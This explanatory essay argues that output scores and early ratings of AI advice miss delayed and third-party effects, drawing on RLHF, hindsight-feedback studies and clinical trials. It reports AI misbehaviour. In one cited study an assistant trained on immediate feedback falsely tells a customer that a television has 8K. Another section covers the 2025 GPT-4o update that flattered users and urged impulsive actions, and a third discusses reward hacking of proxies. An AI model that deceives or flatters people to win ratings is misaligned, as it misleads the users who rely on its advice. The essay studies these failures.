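# Why evaluations of AI output miss the delayed and collateral effects of AI recommendations

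## What an output score measures and what it leaves out

Evaluating an AI system means measuring what it can do and how well. Evaluators usually give the system a set of requests, collect its answers, and grade each one against a key, an expert's judgement, a user's opinion or a second AI model's rating. The grade is an output score. Developers use output scores to compare systems, decide whether a new version is ready for release, and train the next one.

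People often ask AI systems for recommendations, such as which treatment to try, whether to accept a job offer, or how to repair a piece of software. A recommendation does little until somebody acts on it, and its effects can appear weeks or years later. Delayed effects appear only after the evaluation has ended. Collateral effects fall on someone or something other than the user and the goal that the evaluators scored. An output score reflects these effects only to the extent that the grader foresaw them.

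### From the output to the outcome

Several steps lie between an AI system's answer and its consequences. The system produces an output, and the recipient adopts all, some or none of it (uptake). The recipient then acts, and the outcome is what that action changes for the recipient and possibly for other people or a resource they share.

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) similarly divides the evaluation of AI tools in low- and middle-income countries into four levels. The first covers the AI system's performance, and the second covers whether people use the product and keep using it. The third covers changes in users' thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and the fourth covers results such as learning, illness and income. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A student can use a tutoring app heavily and learn little, and someone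 with a poor diet can talk to a health chatbot every day without changing what they eat.

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading, usually covers only the first step. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of programming problems from open-source projects, and an AI system solves a problem when its code passes the project's tests. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four programmers who maintain three of those projects review 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) notes that the systems, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had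 no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so the result does not establish a limit on what such systems can do. It does show that many changes that pass the tests would not be accepted, and even a maintainer's approval does not measure how a change affects the people who run the software.

Users usually rate an answer right after reading it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a study that asked people to judge an answer at the time and again later, after they had had a chance to use it. The two judgements often disagreed, probably because people notice fluency and coherence immediately but find out later whether an answer was useful. Asking raters to think ahead only partly helps. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters ranked pieces of advice once by what the advice seeker would want now and once by what would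 help in the longer term, but the second ranking was still a prediction. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) has the same limit. It found that AI advice can be rated higher in quality than crowdsourced human advice, but its studies were single-shot, and it leaves the long-term effects of such advice as an open question.

Some harms also build up over many conversations, so they do not appear in any single answer. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, lists regret, hardened beliefs and gradual over-reliance among these harms, and cites families who describe weeks of growing dependence before a crisis. Such accounts are evidence that these harms occur, but they do not show how often. Without a comparison group, they also cannot show how much the chatbot contributed and how much was due to an illness that had already begun.

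A trial supplies a comparison group. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who receives the system, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. An A/B test is a randomised trial in which a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of its users. The second group's outcomes are used to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the recommendation, or with a different one. Researchers report the difference between the groups with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if they repeated the trial many times, a stated share of such ranges (usually 95%) would contain the true effect. Benchmark builders often do no statistical testing; *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 16% involved any.

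An A/B test measures only what its metric covers. The Center for Global Development recommends A/B tests at the second level of its evaluation framework, where the metrics are whether people start using a product and whether they return, and suggests them at the third level for measuring changes in behaviour. A company could also use an A/B test to follow its users' health or income for a year, but clicks and return visits are already in its logs. The comparison also assumes that the version one person gets doesn't affect other people's outcomes. Statisticians call it interference when this assumption fails.

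### Two quantities, and when they agree

Let x be a request, y the system's answer and s(x, y) the grade. The system's output score is the average grade:

S = E[s(x, y)]

E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. Now take the recommendation policy, the rule by which the system turns requests into recommendations. Let uⱼ(t) be the change in how well things go for party j at time t, relative to the counterfactual, and let wⱼ be the weight on that party. The value of the policy is:

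V = E[Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ uⱼ(t)]

The sum over j covers everyone the recommendation affects. The sum over t runs to the consequence horizon, the length of time over which the evaluators count effects. Someone has to choose that length and the weights, because no amount of data can determine them.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a measure similar to V. It defines "utility" as the change in a person's capability to reach a goal through use of an AI system. This capability can be compared with what the person could do before using the system, which shows lasting change, or with what they could do unaided at the same moment, which shows immediate help. The paper keeps the indicators of capability separate and treats a weighted sum as a convenience for reporting, because a sum can hide losses to some people. The same objection applies to V, since a policy can have a high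 V and still seriously harm a small group. Evaluators who calculate V therefore have reason to publish its terms alongside the total.

Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a company deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The seller reports that the assistant passes 89% of coding tests and that engineers close tickets 32% faster, and on those figures the company would go ahead. Mondal and Bhardwaj then list the parties whose goals differ: senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the people who use the company's software. The two figures measure little of what happens to the people who use the software.

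The baseline in V does not affect how two systems rank, because V subtracts the same amount from both. It matters a great deal when deciding whether to deploy either one. As the Center for Global Development points out, the alternative to an AI tool may be a human teacher or a paper form, and a tool that is better than nothing may still be worse than either of those.

S itself depends on which requests the evaluators choose. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a widely used sepsis detection model, sold by the medical software company Epic, that had strong results in internal validation but missed 67% of cases in use. That failure involved no delay and no third party. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper that draws on practitioners' experience, lists what else can change between testing a model and using it in a product: the instructions, the tools, the safeguards, the users and the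 consequences of an error.

Ranking systems by S can give the same order as ranking them by V even if the two numbers are not equal or proportional. We can write V = bS + R, where b is a positive number that converts points of score into units of value, and R is everything else, including uptake and the effects that the grade omits. The system with the higher S also has the higher V if its lead in S, multiplied by b, is larger than any disadvantage it has in R. A large difference in score is therefore a more reliable sign of which system has the higher V than a small one. A system that recommends ten times the right dose of a drug will rank lower on both measures, but when two systems are a point apart, R may well determine which has the higher V.

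Ruling out reversals altogether is much harder. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a true reward and a proxy that stands in for it hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Ties do not count as opposite orders, so an unhackable proxy can still give a different ranking from the true reward. One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no reversal can occur. If it counts only the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, although the second earns twice the true reward. In this setting, an omission is safe if everything omitted weighs less, combined, than any single thing the proxy counts.

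Skalse and colleagues then consider all policies, including those that choose between actions at random in any proportion. The proxy and the true reward will rank some pair of these policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a small change can break a tie. Suppose two policies tie on the proxy and the second is truly better. Slightly raising the first policy's chance of taking some action that earns proxy reward puts it ahead on the proxy, and if the change is small enough, the second policy is still truly better.

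The result is milder for a finite set of policies, where proxies that permit no reversal always exist. A score can therefore rank five finished systems correctly even though training on it could end in a reversal, because training searches through far more policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since a single possible reversal makes a pair hackable, however unlikely training is to reach it.

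### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a patient with a cough asks two AI systems for advice. The first recommends an antibiotic, and its answer scores 0.9. The second recommends waiting, and its answer scores 0.7. The evaluators then count the effects over three months.

| | Take an antibiotic | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Output score | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Benefit to the patient | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Side effects | −0.2 | 0 |
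| Return visits | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Antibiotic resistance, a cost to others | −0.2 | 0 |
| Value if the patient follows the advice | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Uptake | 75% | 50% |
| Value of the recommendation | 0.225 | 0.40 |

The last row is the product of the two above it because patients who ignore the advice do what they would have done anyway and so add nothing. With b set to 1, the antibiotic advice leads by 0.2 on the score but trails by 0.375 on everything else.

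The example also shows that the ranking depends on which effects the evaluators count. If they leave out resistance, the antibiotic advice is worth 0.375, still slightly below the 0.45 for the advice to wait. If they leave out only the return visits, both are worth 0.45. If they leave out both effects, the antibiotic advice is worth 0.60 and ranks first, as it does on the output score. Uptake matters too, because the advice to wait has value only if patients follow it. If fewer than about 28% of patients accepted it, the antibiotic advice would have the higher value even with resistance and return visits counted.

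A better grader might have avoided the reversal. If doctors had already used outcome studies to write a guideline against antibiotics for ordinary coughs, and the evaluators had graded by it, the first answer would have scored badly at once. A score can reflect a recommendation's consequences when the answer key is based on knowledge of them. This is hardest for recommendations whose consequences nobody has studied yet.

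Three months is also a long time to wait for a result, so it is appealing to use a surrogate, an early measurement that takes the place of a late outcome. V is an average over many patients. One patient's quick recovery after taking the antibiotic proves little, because any single outcome depends partly on luck.

### Testing systems in use

One response to the gap is to test AI systems while people use them. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-stage procedure for doing so, starting from a distinction between three kinds of effect. Primary effects are the immediate outputs of a model in isolation. Secondary effects are what those outputs lead to in everyday life, such as a change in how a team divides its work. Over longer periods, these add up to tertiary effects, such as a change in a firm's productivity. Much of the literature uses just two categories, with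 first-order effects covering the accuracy or toxicity of an answer and second-order effects covering the longer-term results of using the system.

The argument for testing in use is that second-order effects depend on people as well as on the model. Users phrase the same question differently, misread answers, check some and trust others, and find uses that no designer planned. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call this variation "user entropy" and argue that benchmarks remove it as noise, although it can determine whether a deployment succeeds. They describe a workplace where capability scores alone would have suggested a gain in productivity. Researchers who observed the staff found that they handled several AI-assisted tasks at once, took on a wider range of work and worked more intensely.

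Schwartz and Waters sort the available evidence into three layers. The first includes benchmarks, preference rankings and knowledge of what a model can do in principle. The second includes usability tests, pilots and incident reports, and the third includes long field studies and monitoring across many sites. They compare most current evaluation to a clinical trial and the missing third layer to epidemiology. This gives benchmarks too much credit, since a clinical trial measures what happens to patients. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) offers a closer parallel, in which field tests of AI start small and controlled, as drug trials do, and then expand to ordinary settings where new side effects can appear.

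A study that recruits only AI users will miss collateral effects. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues suggest also recruiting people who do not use AI and giving their responses extra weight in the analysis. They acknowledge that such studies are slower than automated tests, require the protections that apply to research on human subjects, and may be beyond many teams working alone. They illustrate their procedure with a chatbot in a classroom, but do not report testing whether organisations that follow it make better decisions about AI than organisations that rely on benchmarks.

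### Consequence horizon and task horizon

Researchers now test AI systems on "long-horizon" tasks, but these tests measure how much work a system can finish and leave out the effects that follow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes half the time. METR still publishes this measure for new models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, using more than a hundred software tasks. This task horizon is separate from the consequence horizon, the period after the work ends in which its effects appear. A doctor can write "wait and see" in a few seconds, so the advice has a tiny task horizon, but its consequences run for months. A system might also spend a simulated working week on a piece of software and be graded as soon as the tests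 pass, so the grade would leave out the software's later effects.

As the field defines them, "outcome" and "long horizon" describe the task itself, not its later effects. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own), defines a task as a desired end state with a checkable criterion of completion. The task's horizon is the number of decisions or actions needed to reach that state. The survey uses "outcome-only" for signals that give a single pass or fail at the end of the task, which is still an output score. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) identifies five meanings of "long horizon", all within the task: the number of actions required, the number of milestones, the depth of the chain of dependent steps, the duration of the run, and the amount of earlier history in front of the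 model.

Some benchmarks capture part of the delayed effects because they let one piece of work affect the next. Peng and colleagues describe ChainSWE, which gives a system a series of bugs to fix in the same software. Systems fixed 58.9% of the bugs on average when they started each one from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. The second score therefore included some of the delayed damage from poor repairs. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that goes further, in which the AI developer Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had the model Claude run a small office shop with real customers and real money, so a bad decision about stock or prices could lose the shop money. But the shop's accounts don't show how customers fared with what they bought, and ChainSWE doesn't measure the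 effects on people who depend on the software.

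## Why feedback given too early rewards bad advice

Someone who rates a recommendation before acting on it has to predict how it will turn out. Much of what they know about their options comes from the answer they are rating, so an answer that oversells an option will make both their prediction and their rating too high. If developers then train the system on such ratings, it learns to raise people's expectations, whether or not its recommendations meet them.

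Developers commonly train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes foresight feedback, which depends on the rater's prediction of the consequences, from hindsight feedback, which the rater gives after seeing real or simulated consequences. Raters who are asked to think ahead still give foresight feedback. The expert raters in *When AI Gives Advice*, for example, were told to imagine that the person would follow the advice consistently for the next few months.

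Liang and colleagues use a shopping assistant to illustrate the problem. A simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Of the three televisions the assistant has information about, two have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. The third costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give a resolution. After training on immediate feedback, the assistant claimed that the $1,010 television had 8K, and the customer chose it. After training on hindsight feedback, the assistant recommended the $1,438 television.

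Some invented values show why the false claim gets a higher rating. Suppose the customer values the $1,010 television at 1 if it has 8K and at −1 if it doesn't, values the $1,438 television at 0.7, and one in four televisions with no stated resolution turns out to have 8K. A customer who believes the false claim expects a value of 1 from the cheaper television and 0.7 from the honest recommendation, so the false claim is rated higher. But the cheaper television is worth only 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5 on average. If the customer rated the two answers after delivery, they would usually rate the honest one higher.

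### How an answer can change its own rating

To state the difference formally, let s be the state of the world, such as which televisions really have 8K, and let z be the person's state of mind after the conversation, including their beliefs. EU(s, z) is the utility the person can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z. In a slightly simplified notation, Liang and colleagues define two values:

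Foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

Here b(s | z) is the person's belief about the world, and P(s | w) is the belief of a world model (a model that simulates what happens next) given its information w.

The person's state of mind, z, appears twice in the foresight value, so an assistant can raise this value either by helping the person act better or by making the person believe the world is better than it is. In the hindsight value, z affects only what the person does. As long as the developers keep the conversation out of w, changing the person's beliefs can raise the hindsight value only if the person also acts differently.

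A rater with hindsight still sees only some of the consequences, and Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the missing part can matter. Suppose the rater sees N steps of consequences, the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. The unseen steps can then change the difference in value between two recommendations by at most:

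γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The theorem also assumes a "Boltzmann-rational" rater, who sometimes picks the worse option, but less often when the options differ more in value. As N increases, this rater's choices approach those of someone who could see every consequence.

The number of steps needed depends on γ. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit on the error is 9 at zero steps, which Liang and colleagues equate with ordinary RLHF. It falls to about 3.1 at ten steps and 0.05 at fifty. If late effects matter almost as much as early ones, so that γ is 0.999, the limit is still about 950 at fifty steps. A short look ahead is therefore safe only if most of the value arrives early. The theorem covers the error from stopping too soon, but not errors in the simulated consequences. The rewards also reflect only the preferences of the person who gets the advice, so harm to other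 people counts only if that person cares about it.

### From biased ratings to sycophancy

Foresight feedback can also produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they conflict with the facts or sound judgement. A user may not discover that a belief is mistaken until they act on it, and until then an answer that agrees with them looks accurate.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training turns a bias in the ratings into a change in behaviour. The direction of the change depends on a covariance, calculated over the answers that the model would have given before this training, between agreeing with the user and the learned reward. In a simple case where each answer either agrees or doesn't, and a share p of answers agree, the covariance is:

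p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing)

To a first approximation, training makes the model more sycophantic if answers that agree with the user receive higher reward on average, even if raters don't prefer flattery every time.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. They derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from increasing while keeping the model as close as possible to the one training would otherwise produce. The correction addresses a bias developers have already identified. It would probably not have helped the television customer, who had no belief about the $1,010 model for the assistant to agree with.

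### Training on simulated consequences

Hindsight feedback doesn't require a list of biases, but real consequences take time to appear, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A simulated customer talks to the assistants of two shops and buys one of three items or nothing at each. The customer then learns from a world model whether the purchase has the feature they needed, and states which shop they prefer. For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other assistants on preferences the customer gave before learning the outcome.

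They tested the method in three settings: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each item had eight attributes. The description of each attribute could be favourable, unfavourable or missing, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible descriptions for each type of item. The assistants were two small language models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer. They trained each assistant on 10,000 comparisons.

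In the shop, simulated customers were very satisfied with Llama-2-7B when it was trained on immediate feedback, but it served them badly. Liang and colleagues measured "true utility", an objective score for how well a customer's decision met their needs. Under PPO, a training method in which the model keeps producing new answers for a reward model to score, immediate feedback led to an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71. Under DPO, which trains directly on a fixed set of comparisons, the figures were 0.95 and −0.51. Hindsight raised true utility to 0.18 under both methods, but satisfaction fell to 0.41 under PPO and 0.35 under DPO. Liang and colleagues report that hindsight improved alignment in all three settings in the version they published at a computational linguistics conference in 2026.

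Some of the effect carried over to other tasks. On a sycophancy test, which measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, the original Llama-3-8B scored 68.5%. Training on immediate feedback raised this to 70.0%, and training with hindsight lowered it to 66.7%. These differences are small. Hindsight training had a larger effect on factual accuracy, raising the average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while the model trained on immediate feedback scored 0.43.

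Simulated customers may not behave like real ones, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each participant completed one of ten shopping scenarios with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, assigned at random. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

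| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An evaluation that stopped at the first rating would have found almost no difference between the assistants. That rating also correlated significantly with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), but not for the one trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47). Even if a company had checked its satisfaction ratings against outcomes for an honest assistant, the same ratings could therefore mislead the company after it retrained the assistant.

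The participants spent about five minutes on the task, worked from requirements the researchers had set, and did not buy anything with their own money. They also learned whether the product had a feature, which is exactly the kind of fact the hindsight training had used. The assistants' replies were written in advance, so the 200 participants saw conversations from only ten scenarios. The study is good evidence that early ratings can miss a large difference in outcomes, but weaker evidence of how large the difference would be in a real shop.

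In a separate check of ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the simulated customer's preferred shop matched the human majority's every time. This is encouraging, but a simulation that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time.

### When the AI's own simulation is good enough

Liang and colleagues claim that even the assistant's own world model can simulate the outcomes. They argue that if the world model has not seen the conversation, any mistakes it makes do not depend on what the assistant said, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to manipulate them. To test this, they simulated the outcomes with Llama-2-7B instead of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Under PPO, true utility was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with the larger model and far above the −0.71 with immediate feedback.

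The argument holds for deception but not for honest mistakes. The assistant's answer still affects what the person does, and a world model can be right about some actions and wrong about others. Suppose a medical assistant wrongly believes that antibiotics shorten ordinary coughs. If the same model simulates the consequences, the simulated patients who take antibiotics will recover quickly, and raters will reward the recommendation. Training will then reinforce the error even though the assistant has no incentive to lie.

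To be useful, a world model has to rank the available actions correctly, but it can get some details wrong. Ranking is fairly easy in the simulated shop, where a product's list of features largely determines whether it meets the customer's needs. An employer's reaction to a demand for higher pay is much harder to simulate, and a model that gives bad advice about such a demand may well simulate the reaction badly too. Outcomes from a separate model, or from records of real cases, would be less likely to reflect the assistant's mistakes.

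Developers could also lose the protection by including the conversation in the world model's instructions. The world model could then treat the assistant's false claim about 8K as true and simulate the customer receiving a television with 8K.

Even an accurate simulation can mislead if it shows only what happened after the chosen action. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two had them, at $950 and $770. An assistant trained with partial hindsight, in which customers learn only some of the relevant facts, said that only the $950 dishwasher met the requirement. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome looked fine. Full information about all the options would have shown that the $770 dishwasher had them too. A simulation can provide that information, but someone who follows real advice usually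 sees only the result of the option they took.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions that unfold over many stages, and suggest simulations that adapt as events develop. Each extra stage would also add a prediction that the world model could get wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to its model GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

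The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

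Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of tasks, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process did not test for it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

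The A/B test was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. It used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the new version then does well in the test. A larger test would have measured users' preferences more precisely, but not whether the advice was good.

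OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The episode fits the mechanism that Liang and colleagues describe, but it cannot show how much the user ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI's account also gives no figures for what users did with the advice or how they fared afterwards. Early measurements can work well when evaluators know what to look for. This problem became clear within two days, so a test for sycophancy before the release might have caught it without long follow-up.

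OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its release. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily.

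In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI reported that by August it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. OpenAI does not explain the new measurements there, but it treats daily, weekly or monthly return visits as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits come later than a thumbs-up, but people may also return because they have become dependent on the chatbot, which OpenAI acknowledges in the same post can happen in rare cases. Neither return visits nor long-term satisfaction can replace measuring people's well-being after they follow personal advice.

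### Asking users again later

Another way to get hindsight feedback is to ask real users for a second rating. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a May 2026 study that found early and late judgements often disagree, did this with eight people over two weeks. They installed a browser extension that recognised conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics likely to lead to action, such as shopping, travel and homework, and prompted them to rate the answer. It prompted them again when they opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation. The study recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average about 44 hours later.

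Only the trust ratings changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045), with 32 falling and 8 rising. One version of the paper describes this as a rise in trust, but it calculates each change as the first rating minus the second, so its average change of +0.38 means that trust fell. Accuracy and clarity ratings varied the most, with changes in both directions, while harmfulness ratings barely changed.

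Interviews suggest some reasons participants changed their ratings. Some had run code that the AI system wrote or tried out ideas they had discussed with it. Others had come across new information. One participant was completely sure about a policy because an AI system had described it, until a reply to a work email led her to check another source and learn that the policy had been repealed. Another read several papers for a school project and then raised his ratings of the answer's relevance and accuracy. Hindsight can therefore correct ratings that were too low as well as too high.

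Eight people are too few to estimate how often early ratings are wrong, or by how much. Each participant supplied several of the 71 follow-up ratings, so one or two people could account for most of the fall in trust. The study also compared at least five kinds of rating, and five independent tests would produce at least one result below p = 0.05 about 23% of the time even if nothing had changed.

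The sample was also narrow. Homework made up 69% of the conversations, and two weeks is too short for the consequences of most career or financial decisions to appear. The extension could not detect advice that people followed without receiving a matching email. One participant said that the repeated surveys made them notice how affirming the AI system was, so the questions may have changed the answers. The study also did not measure objective outcomes, so a lower rating might reflect better information or hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been predictable. The study mainly shows that researchers can collect second ratings during ordinary use. A larger version could compare those ratings with what happened.

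Some users report consequences without being asked. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, counted a user's regret as a result of the AI's influence only if the user explicitly linked the action to something the AI said or did in that conversation. A user who says that an email written by the AI backfired would count, but one who mentions a terrible decision last week, with no reference to the AI, would not. This rule keeps researchers from blaming the AI for every mistake that users mention, but it misses people who never came back to report a bad result and people who came back without saying why they had acted. Even when a user does blame the AI, the conversation doesn't show what would have happened without it.

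## When better decisions do and do not improve outcomes

A few studies have compared decisions made with and without AI, measuring both the quality of the decisions and their outcomes. Two of these studies tested the same tool at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The first mainly counted clinicians' errors, and the second mainly counted patients who did not recover as they should have.

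The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the electronic medical record. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow marks advice the clinician can open. Red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge but can overrule.

### Fewer errors at Penda Health

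*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

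Errors were very common in both groups. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it had such an error.

The gain depended on how much clinicians used the tool. In the first month, when they had little encouragement to use it, treatment errors were only 4% lower, and the confidence interval included zero. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell from 35–40% to about 20%.

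Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients did not answer, so Korom and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### What the later trial could detect

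The second study's main outcome was patients' recovery. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, to work with or without AI Consult. The trial was cluster-randomised, so all of a clinician's patients were in the same group.

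The records improved again. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that it judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool (95% CI 1.25 to 2.34). The odds ratio for the diagnosis was 1.74.

Treatment failure within 14 days was about as common with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) as without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a life-threatening event or death. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% CI 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13). Because treatment failure was rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so the best estimate is a reduction in risk of about 23%, with a confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

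The raw percentages slightly favour care without the tool, but the adjusted estimate leans towards the tool, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to fail treatment with or without the tool, the raw comparison partly measures differences between clinics. Within clinics, 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool, although each was very imprecise.

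Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a much larger benefit than the earlier reduction in errors would suggest. If treatment failures fell by the same proportion as treatment errors, 13%, they would drop from 2.0% to 1.74%. The trial was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1% with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is that large. Agweyu and colleagues assumed that clustering would raise the number of patients needed by half, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

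Under the same assumption, a trial of this size has only about a 12% chance of detecting a 13% reduction and about a 16% chance of detecting a 16% reduction, which is how much diagnostic errors fell. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 130,000 patients for the smaller reduction and 83,000 for the larger. The trial would therefore probably have missed a benefit proportional to the fall in errors, and its confidence interval includes a benefit of that size. Very large effects are unlikely, though, because the interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

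### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer failures

The trial had too little statistical power to settle the question, but the true effect may also be small. The most obvious reason is that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, argues in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A cold, for example, goes away even if the clinician misdiagnoses it.

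The two Penda studies suggest that most treatment errors had no visible effect within two weeks. Without the tool, about 57% of visits in the first study involved a treatment error, but only 2% of patients in the second study had a treatment failure. Even if treatment errors caused every failure, only about one error in 28 would have led to a failure. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different patients and used different raters, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain.

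Some of those errors may still matter later. Overlooked high blood pressure may contribute to a stroke ten years later, and an unnecessary antibiotic may harm other people by promoting resistance. A 14-day count includes neither harm, and Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that their follow-up may have been too short. For high blood pressure, though, longer follow-up of these patients might show little benefit, because the tool did not increase new diagnoses. Clinicians diagnosed it in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those they assessed without it.

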